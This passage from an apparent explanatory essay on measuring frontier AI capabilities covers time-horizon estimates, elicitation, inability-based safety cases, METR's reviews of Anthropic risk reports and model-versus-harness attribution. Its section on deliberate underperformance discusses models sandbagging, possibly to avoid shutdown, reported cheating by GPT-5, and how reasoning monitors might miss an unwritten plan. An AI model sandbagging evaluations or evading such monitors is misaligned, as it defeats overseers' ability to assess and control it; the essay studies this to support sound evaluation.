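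A few tasks can then change the estimate a lot. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the older task set, counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models. One more success raises the success rate in that range by seven percentage points. On a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.5, a seven-point rise around the middle would move the 50% horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to nearly 8 hours.

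The published intervals are correspondingly wide. METR gives 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, whereas its earlier intervals extended about a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate is about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The upper limit is further from the estimate than the lower one because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. For Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy.

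The shape of the fitted curve is another source of error. Opus 4.6 failed some very short tasks, and changing those failures to successes would lower its estimated horizon by about a quarter, because the curve would become steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length. Better performance should not lower the estimate, and this effect suggests that one simple curve does not fit both very short and very long tasks.

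Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the models' separate intervals suggest, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. But the comparisons still depend on which tasks are in the set. When METR enlarged its set in January 2026 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, GPT-5's rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new estimates were within the old intervals.

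### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded to the ceiling by publishing new tests on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research and development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding.

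In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results limit what a long horizon on software tasks can show about research as a whole, since choosing a good question is a large part of research. The results also depend more on the judges than those of a coding test do, so it would help to know how many designs by human researchers the same staff would have found useful.

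Longer tasks let a test measure longer time horizons, but it is harder to establish how long those tasks take people, because few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test. If METR has to estimate these times and its estimates are all twice as long as they should be, the measured horizon will also be twice as long as it should be.

### Whether the tasks are realistic

METR's original tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Lee points out that much real work depends on other people and tasks, that its goals can change, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. *How to game the METR plot* adds that many of the tasks in the critical range are cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning problems. Developers train their models specifically for such work, so gains there may not carry over to other work.

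Internal company figures support the criticism. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons projected from general benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because task length depends on who is timed, and an expert who knows the program may finish up to ten times faster than a skilled outsider. The projections may also be wrong, because they extend METR's trend beyond the models METR measured.

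High success rates on real work are also hard to reach for reasons unrelated to ability. If 15% of requests are too vague for anyone to complete, a system has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and tool errors and still found a large gap.

A test can overstate what a system does at work and still track its improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long. If the tasks were comparable, the length that agents could manage at these success rates more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds slower growth at an 80% success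 rate, where failures on short tasks matter more. A single time horizon for "AI research" also hides variation between kinds of work, since the success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

### Whether capability has equal units

Another criticism, which would apply even if every task were realistic, is that nobody has shown that ten extra points on a test always represent the same gain in ability. A rise of 10°C, by contrast, is the same change in temperature from any starting point. Time horizons don't avoid this problem, because equal amounts of time need not represent equal amounts of ability, even though every hour is the same length. A fluent reader may finish a letter in one minute while a beginner with a dictionary needs an hour, but few people would call the fluent reader 60 times as good at the language.

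The horizon gives strange results if it is taken literally as a scale of capability. METR's later estimates are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. The 426-minute gain from one version to the next would then exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the same gain is about 1.3 and looks like an ordinary step. The data cannot determine which scale is right for capability.

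The choice of tasks can also distort a trend. Ziegler and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. Around then, leading models were progressing from the shortest tasks in METR's set to the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady improvement would look like acceleration at that point.

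Defenders of the time-horizon measure can reply that many useful claims do not need equal units. If a system completes half of a stated set of eight-hour tasks and last year's system completed a tenth, the new system is better at those tasks on any scale. An employer who pays by the hour may also care directly about how long tasks take. But these points do not justify claiming that a model is "twice as capable" because its horizon doubled, or that AI progress in general is accelerating because one curve bends upward.

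## Showing that a system cannot do something

One confirmed success proves that a system can do a task, however many other attempts failed. A failure proves much less, because the cause may be the instructions, the tools or the budget rather than a limit of the model. For example, GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 of the 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's scored run of FrontierMath Erdős, but it solved three of those 66 when given larger budgets, varied harnesses and further attempts.

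Repeating a failed test does not solve this problem, because the upper bound from the rule of three applies only to the harness, budget and instructions used in the repeated runs. A thousand runs with an unsuitable tool would precisely measure only how the system performs with that tool. A claim that a system cannot do something therefore depends on how good the elicitation was.

### How to elicit a system's best performance

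The effort required to elicit a capability depends on who might misuse the system. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) accept limited elicitation when the threat comes from unskilled attackers, but want the best available methods when the attackers are sophisticated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to match the resources of the relevant attackers, and notes that the developer could say more about what it assumes those resources are.

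Thorough elicitation involves six steps.

1. Remove refusals for the test. A model that declines a request has not shown that it would fail at the task. A developer can test a copy that it has not trained to refuse, but outside evaluators need the developer to give them one.
2. Supply suitable tools. The system should have what a person would use for the same work, such as a web browser, a programming environment or specialist software.
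3. Tune the harness on practice tasks. Evaluators read the transcripts and look for failures unrelated to ability, as when an agent gives up early or submits a correct answer in the wrong format. They change the instructions or the software and try again, until such failures stop and further rounds bring little improvement. The practice tasks have to be separate from the test, or the harness may end up fitted to the test's own questions.
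4. Raise the computing budget until the gains level off. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower limit on what the system can do.
5. Fine-tune the model where access allows. Fine-tuning means training a copy a little further, here on examples of the task done well.
6. Record the effort. Goemans and colleagues want an independent reviewer to see a report of the methods along with the transcripts of individual runs.

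Evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not give one overall figure for how much these steps add. On the Erdős conjectures, the scored run produced two solutions. All the attempts together produced three more and cost about eleven times as much as that run.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that success rises with the complexity of the harness and then flattens, but presents this as an untested hypothesis. Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal harness, reached about 74% on SWE-bench Verified. A separate project started with a similarly simple harness, used software to improve it automatically, and reached 71.9%. These results come from different studies, so they do not isolate the effect of the harness. Contamination may also explain part of the pattern, because a model that has memorized a published fix needs little help from its harness. The results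 are therefore a poor basis for assuming that a simple harness is good enough for testing dangerous abilities.

Evaluators can follow public leaderboards to learn which methods work best, but some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret. Goemans and colleagues add that a government may have better training examples than the evaluators, such as a private database of software flaws. Evaluators could then underestimate what the government could get from the model, even if they fine-tune it carefully.

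### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also fail a task because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a model might do this to avoid being shut down, though in 2024 they thought the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. Developers now consider the possibility in their own risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the harm that sandbagging could cause, and lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

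Reading the model's reasoning is one way to look for sandbagging. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The same review detected many cases of cheating, which is some evidence that it could catch misconduct when the model wrote about it. In other experiments, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, its text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice that it had used the clue. An elaborate plan to underperform would probably leave similar traces, but a model might be able to give a wrong answer without writing down a plan.

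Evaluators can also ask the developer for information they cannot get from a test. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and METR said the answers increased its confidence that the results were not misleading. METR's conclusion therefore depends partly on OpenAI's answers being accurate and complete.

Fine-tuning provides a third kind of evidence. If a model has been hiding an ability, training it on correct solutions should bring the ability out and raise its score sharply. If the score doesn't jump, that suggests the model lacks the ability but doesn't prove it. Goemans and colleagues point out that the examples may suit the model badly, or that the training may not carry over to new tasks.

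With these methods, evaluators can conclude that sandbagging is unlikely in a particular model, but they can't exclude it.

### The premises of an inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for a current AI system, based on the claim that the system could not cause serious harm even if it attempted to. Goemans and colleagues developed this kind of argument in detail for cyberattacks. It has five premises:

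1. The threat requires certain abilities.
2. The test tasks are a good substitute for those abilities.
3. The system fails the tasks.
4. The elicitation was adequate.
5. The margin below the dangerous level is wide enough to cover later improvement.

Goemans and colleagues work out which abilities a threat requires by specifying an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without technical expertise who uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. They recommend testing at least the easiest threats, reasoning that a system that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This reasoning is less reliable for AI than for people. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some very short tasks in METR's set but solved some of the hardest, so a system that fails an easy task may still succeed at a difficult one.

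Nobody can list every attack in advance, either. For new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline quickly. They acknowledge that harm could come faster than the response and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer also can't recall a model after publishing its weights.

The main danger in a test of ability is that the tasks are too easy, but in a test of inability it is that they are too hard, because the system could fail them and still be able to help with a real attack. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the system does badly. They use capture-the-flag exercises, which are easy to grade and come in many levels of difficulty. To interpret the scores, evaluators need to know how people of different skill levels do on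 the same exercises without AI, but volunteers in such experiments may lack the motivation of real attackers.

Recorded failures also have to be real. Graders that reject correct solutions, like those in SWE-bench Verified, make it too easy to support a claim of inability. METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure can have the same effect, and it produced the lowest of the three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator arguing that a system cannot do something should report the result under the scoring rule least favorable to that argument.

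Evaluators must also show that the system fails in each way an attacker might use it. Testing people in conversation with a model doesn't show what an attacker could do by building an agent from it, and testing the agent alone leaves out what a person could contribute. Goemans and colleagues therefore want experts to help choose the combination of tests. Their argument for adequate elicitation covers insufficient effort by evaluators and sandbagging, in which the system deliberately underperforms, but they assume without evidence that these are the only important ways to underestimate a system.

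The margin matters because a system can improve after release even if the developer does not change the model. Users may write better harnesses, spend more on computing or fine-tune the model. Goemans and colleagues do not make the margin a separate claim, but they recommend conservative thresholds for the same reason. The developer sets its limit well below the dangerous level, so that some improvement after release does not make the system dangerous. The developer has to forecast that improvement to choose the margin, and revisit the forecast as methods improve. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

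Weaknesses in several premises add up. If each of the five had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. If one premise were false, the system might still be incapable, but the argument would no longer show it. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, and suggest that future work should assign probabilities.

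### An example with invented figures

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new system can't raise an unskilled attacker to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The figures in this example are invented. The test has 40 tasks, each of which involves finding a flaw in a program. Unskilled people with a web search solve an average of 4 tasks, and apprentices solve 24. To leave a margin, the developer has promised to add safeguards if the system solves 16 or more.

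| Stage of elicitation, each added to the last | Tasks solved out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary version, simple harness, $10 per task | 3 |
| Copy of the model without refusals | 6 |
| Suitable tools and a tuned harness | 9 |
| Budget of $40 per task | 11 |
| Budget of $160 per task | 12 |
| Fine-tuning on solved practice tasks | 13 |

If the developer had stopped at the first stage, it would have reported a success rate of 7.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 3% to 20%. The final rate is 32.5%, far above that interval. The interval accounts for the uncertainty from testing only 40 tasks, but not for weak elicitation.

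The results give some reason to think the budget was large enough. The first fourfold increase added two tasks and the next added only one, although differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The final score of 13 is below the developer's limit of 16 (40%), but its interval runs from 20% to 48%, so the developer can't be confident that the system would stay below the limit on a larger set of similar tasks. The developer has better evidence that the system working alone falls short of apprentices, who solve 60%. This does not settle the original question, because an unskilled person working with the system may do better than either alone, and the developer has not tested that combination.

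The score is also only three tasks below the limit, so a better harness released next month could be enough to reach it. The cautious decision would be to add the safeguards now, even though the measured score does not require them.

### Acting without proof of inability

OpenAI sets levels called "High" and "Critical" for dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August, it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, and it paused internal work with the model unless that work met stricter controls. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

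Only the September statement is a finding that a model had reached a level. The February designation was a decision to apply safeguards without waiting for proof, and "cannot rule out" means that the case that the model lacked the capability was incomplete. A headline saying that OpenAI had found Astra critically dangerous would have been wrong in early August but correct in September.

The precaution makes sense when one of the two possible mistakes would do more harm than the other. If a developer restricts a harmless system, some users lose access, but the developer can restore it later. If the developer wrongly declares a dangerous system incapable, attackers may do irreversible harm. However, a developer that restricts every model it is unsure about may keep useful tools from the people who defend against attacks.

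In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic found that a model had reached one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next, which concerns novel weapons. Demonstrated successes can show that a model has reached a threshold, but the finding that it has not reached the next one is an inability claim and requires all five premises. The choice of tasks is especially hard to defend for novel weapons, because evaluators can't compare their tests with a real example.

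Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's August risk report includes revised thresholds for novel weapons and the automation of AI research. A reader comparing two system cards should therefore check whether "not reached" refers to the same threshold in both.

Once a developer can't show that its system lacks a dangerous ability, it has to argue that its safeguards will work, and safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the report of that name, describes how Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

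### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development in any field. Its main evidence was that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate.

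Some of METR's objections concern the link between the threat and the ability Anthropic tried to rule out. AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example by doing the programming, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument.

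The evidence of failure was also weak. Opus 4.6 scored too close to the top on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to reveal any limit, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so the risk could still have been substantial even if all 16 had chosen it.

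Five of the 16 employees did not initially choose that answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 of 16. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It also warned that contacting only the employees whose answers implied higher risk could bias the results, although it had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured them.

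The survey's wording may also have encouraged low estimates. The main question appeared in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR doubted that employees could judge how well a model would perform with the best elicitation, especially a model they had not used much. Its research on programmers had shown that people can misjudge how AI affects their work. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option such as "<1% chance".

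METR based its conclusion partly on evidence from outside the risk report. It had run its own tests, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Public use is a broad form of elicitation because many people try many methods, but it may not reveal what secretive users have achieved. Evidence from public use also comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release the model.

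By August, the problem of saturated tests had grown worse. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic kept its "low" rating for automated research but was noticeably less confident in it. When a system passes almost all of a test, it leaves few failures to use as evidence of what it cannot do. Kinniment and colleagues at METR also say that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

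The August dispute was about an early-warning threshold, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic said that month that it did not believe its models had reached this point. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

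These two judgments are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. A model can cross it while the risk is still low, which gives the developer time to prepare. Anthropic planned to have better protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by then. If it recognized the crossing late, it would lose some of that preparation time even if no harm followed.

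METR had much better access for its review of automated research than outside evaluators often get. Besides Anthropic's internal version of the August report, it had extensive private data, which it used in a separate study of whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review of another part of the August report, was based only on the internal version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about risk.

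Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than "plausible". thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that the threshold appears to have "already been crossed", based on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy. She said this after the October study, whereas METR's more cautious judgment was about the models of mid-July.

Anthropic has not accepted or rejected Cotra's reading in its published response. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, who said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping competitors speed up, but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic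 would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

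## Separating the model's contribution from software, computing budget and human help

A higher score on a test may come from a better model, a better harness, a larger computing budget, more human help, or several of these. Dividing the credit among them is called attribution. It matters because anyone can copy a published harness, but only the developer can supply a model whose weights it keeps private. If a dangerous result came mostly from the harness, restricting access to the model will do less to stop others from repeating it.

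### Changing one part at a time

The basic method is to change one component, hold the others fixed, and compare results on the same tasks. To find out what a new model adds, an evaluator runs the old and new models in the same harness with the same instructions and budget. To find out what a harness adds, the evaluator keeps the model and replaces the harness. These comparisons rarely isolate one component perfectly, because a harness written for one model may suit another badly.

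Budgets are hard to match because "equal" can mean equal money, equal time or an equal number of tokens. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so comparing them at equal tokens means spending two and a half times as much on Astra. Buyers will usually care more about how the models compare when the same amount is spent on each.

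Human help is easy to overlook because much of it comes before the run starts, such as when someone writes a strategy into the harness. An evaluator can remove such help one piece at a time and rerun the test. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes tests with Duke University on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who built the harness therefore deserve much of the credit for the 97.1%.

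Evaluators can also give an older or smaller model exactly the same help. If it does as well as the new model, the new model was not necessary for the result. If it fails, the help was not enough by itself, although the new model might also have failed without it.

### Dividing a gain between model and harness

Suppose an evaluator tests two models in two harnesses and gets these invented success rates.

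| | Plain harness | Better harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% |
| New model | 50% | 80% |

The rate rises from 20% with the old model in the plain harness to 80% with the new model in the better harness, a gain of 60 percentage points. If the evaluator changes the model first, the rate rises to 50%, so the model seems to contribute 30 points and the harness the other 30. If the evaluator changes the harness first, the rate rises to 35%, so the harness seems to contribute 15 points and the model 45.

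The order matters because the two improvements reinforce each other. The better harness adds 15 points to the old model but 30 to the new one, perhaps because only the new model can use the extra tools well. The additional 15 points, called an interaction, appear only when both improvements are present, so they are credited to whichever component is changed last.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them:

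- Model: (30 + 45) / 2 = 37.5 points
- Harness: (30 + 15) / 2 = 22.5 points

The shares add up to 60, and each component gets half of the interaction. This divides credit consistently, but no change that someone could make would produce a gain of 37.5 points. A firm that already uses the better harness would gain 45 points by buying the new model, while a firm with the plain harness would gain 30. Each firm should use the figure for its own harness rather than the average.

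The split also depends on the starting point. Suppose the comparison began with no harness, and neither model could do any of the tasks without one. The total gain would be 80 points. Changing the model would add nothing if done first and 45 points if done last, so the model's average share would be 22.5 points and the harness's 57.5. The harness now gets most of the credit, although the models and the final result are the same as before. A statement such as "the model accounts for 60% of the improvement" therefore means little without the starting point.

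Each additional component requires more testing. Two versions each of the model, harness, budget and instructions give 16 combinations to test and 24 orders to average over. Each combination also has to be tested on many tasks. If each of the four rates in the example came from a separate sample of 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the model's 37.5 points would be about 9 points either way. For the interaction it would be about 17.5, so the evaluator could not be confident that the interaction was real. Using the same tasks for every combination usually narrows these margins.

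### GPT-6 Astra and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness in September 2026. The test consists of turn-based games whose rules and goals a player has to work out by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that humans can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people.

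The harnesses differ mainly in what information they preserve between requests. The Standard harness preserves only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning, and it uses compaction, which summarizes a long conversation to fit the model's context window. OpenAI designed both features for its models. ARC Prize cannot read the private reasoning, so transcripts of Provider Adapter runs omit some of the information the model used.

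ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
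| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different rows, so they differ in effort as well as harness. The adapter adds 36 points when both harnesses use maximum effort and 45 when both use "high". Changing the effort moves the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the adapter. ARC Prize runs each setting once, so the small differences among the adapter scores may be due to chance.

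The argument for using the 62.7% score is that it comes from a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. It can therefore be compared with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the official harness, which shows a very large improvement between the two models. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

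The case for using the 99.9% score is that it shows what the model can do with the software its developer built for it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, explains that the company trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way in its products. When the harness discarded that reasoning after every action, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. An identical interface can therefore put some models at a greater disadvantage than others. The adapter's features are also general and contain no strategy for the games, unlike the hand-crafted harness in the Duke tests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer using OpenAI's models can turn these features on.

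The 62.7% score is the better starting point for comparing models from different companies, but the 99.9% score matters more to someone deciding whether to use Astra or worrying about what others could do with it. Neither score shows that the model is generally intelligent, and ARC Prize says it makes no such claim.

Comparing models by scores from different harnesses is a mistake. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% this way, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too. ARC Prize's *Results* can create the same problem because it lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in a single column that does not name the harness. By late November 2026, that column also had scores above 97% for models from Google and Anthropic. A reader can't tell from the column how much of the rise since July came from better models.

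Fully dividing the credit between Astra and its harness would require GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the adapter on the same games. The closest substitute is an OpenAI experiment in which retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3%. That experiment used the public games, however, while Astra's scores come from a set that ARC Prize keeps mostly private. Assuming Sol would also reach about 38% on that set, the new model would account for more of the gain at maximum effort than the harness, contributing 55 or 60 of the 91 points depending on which of the two is changed first.

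### Comparing systems at equal cost

Greater spending does not explain the adapter's advantage, since the table shows that its most expensive run cost $23,457, less than the $26,098 of the cheapest Standard run. On the games that both harnesses solved, ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. In the Standard harness, lower effort often made the run more expensive, probably because a model that misunderstands a game keeps making useless moves.

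More spending does not always improve results. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), varying the model, harness and test, at a total cost of about $40,000. More reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of the comparisons. Newer models may use the extra effort better, but the finding is a good reason to measure the effect of a budget instead of assuming it.

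Comparing models at equal cost can also reverse their ranking. In the invented example, the new model solves 80% of tasks in the better harness and the old one solves 35%. Suppose the new model costs four times as much per attempt. For the same money, the old model could make four attempts at each task, and its chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.65^4, or 82%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that checking the answers costs almost nothing. If an expert has to spend an hour checking each answer, the new model is likely to be cheaper overall.

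No single budget is right for every purpose, so it is best to test several and report the success rate at each. The reported budget should also include any spending limit. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more. If the cap cut short another model's run, that model's score would not be comparable with Astra's at equal cost.

### Claude Mythos Preview and AISLE

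A public dispute over how to divide credit between model and harness began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found nearly all of them "entirely autonomously, without any human steering". Anthropic limited access to the model to a group of partners and other organizations that maintain important software.

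The security firm AISLE replied that the model mattered less than the system around it. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had featured, isolated the relevant code, and showed it to small, cheap models, often with hints. The models had no tools and answered in a single response. All eight recognized one of the flaws. Their results differed sharply on a subtler flaw, which only one model explained fully, while another declared the code secure. Fort concluded that widely available models could already do much of the analysis once a good system had narrowed the search.

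The critical part of that conclusion is "once a good system had narrowed the search". A large program can have hundreds of thousands of files, and a person looking for an unknown flaw does not know which files matter, what kind of flaw to look for, or whether one exists. Selecting the right piece of code beforehand settles most of these questions. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared searching the selected code to looking for a needle in two pieces of straw instead of a haystack.

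Searching also requires a system to recognize sound code. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave six of the models a repaired version of the code that all eight had recognized as flawed, testing each model three times. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. In a program with 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, a model that flagged the flawed function and two thirds of the sound ones would produce about 6,700 reports, only one of them correct. The false alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, since repaired code closely resembles the flawed original. But even a rate of 1% would produce about 100 false reports alongside the correct one.

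Fort acknowledges these limits. He calls his results an upper bound on what the small models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, and says Mythos Preview is almost certainly very capable. He answers the objection by saying that narrowing the search and filtering out false alarms are the harness's job, and that Anthropic's harness does this too, for example by ranking files before the model examines them. This is a fair point about Anthropic's announcement. "Without any human steering" means that no person directed the search while it was running, but the harness could still have done much of the directing.

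However, such a harness relies on a model to judge which files look promising and which reports are real, and Fort did not test whether the small models could do that. His experiment changed both the model and the amount of help. A better comparison would put Mythos Preview and a small model in the same harness, give both the whole program, and then give both the isolated code. If the small model matched Mythos Preview only on the isolated code, the larger model's advantage would lie in finding that code.

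The comparison should also be at equal cost. The smallest model in Fort's test costs $0.11 per million tokens, while Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million tokens of input for Mythos Preview. The small model could therefore read more than 200 times as much code for the same money. Fort argues that this wider coverage can make up for weaker reasoning, which is plausible, but the comparison would also have to count the time people spend checking false alarms.

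AISLE has better evidence for its view than the small-model test. By April 2026, its own system had found more than 180 flaws that outsiders had validated, in over 30 projects, using a range of models including Anthropic's. This shows that a good system can find real flaws without Mythos Preview, but not that the smallest models could run such a system. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort called the small-model tests "toy experiments" and distinguished them from his firm's actual discoveries. AISLE later claimed to match Mythos at finding flaws, but not at turning them into working attacks. The ability to produce working attacks matters more to someone estimating the danger from attackers than to someone choosing a tool for defense.

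Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free credits for this project, but it sells access to its models and benefits if customers believe that only its newest model can do the work. AISLE sells a competing system that can use many models, so it benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. Evidence that outsiders can check therefore deserves more weight. For Anthropic, this includes the flaws it reported that software maintainers have since repaired. For AISLE, it includes the flaws that maintainers have accepted and the full transcripts of the small-model tests, which Fort published.

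## Judging discoveries and incidents that cannot be rerun

An evaluator who doubts a test score can rerun the test, but a discovery or an attack happens only once. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe research problems as effectively "single use", because once someone publishes a solution, any system with internet access can look it up. Judging such an event is therefore more like an investigation than an experiment, and it has five parts.

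1. Establish that the result is correct. Experts or a proof checker can do this for a proof, and a second laboratory can do it for a finding in biology. For an attack, the victim's own logs should show that it happened.
2. Search for earlier work, including work that uses different terms or that its authors have not yet published.
3. Reconstruct from logs who chose the problem, who supplied ideas and who selected the output that became public.
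4. Count the failed attempts.
5. Obtain confirmation from people without a stake in the answer. Working outside the AI industry is not enough, because mathematicians can attract publicity by overstating what AI contributed to their own papers, as Feng and colleagues point out.

### Ten "unsolved" problems with published solutions

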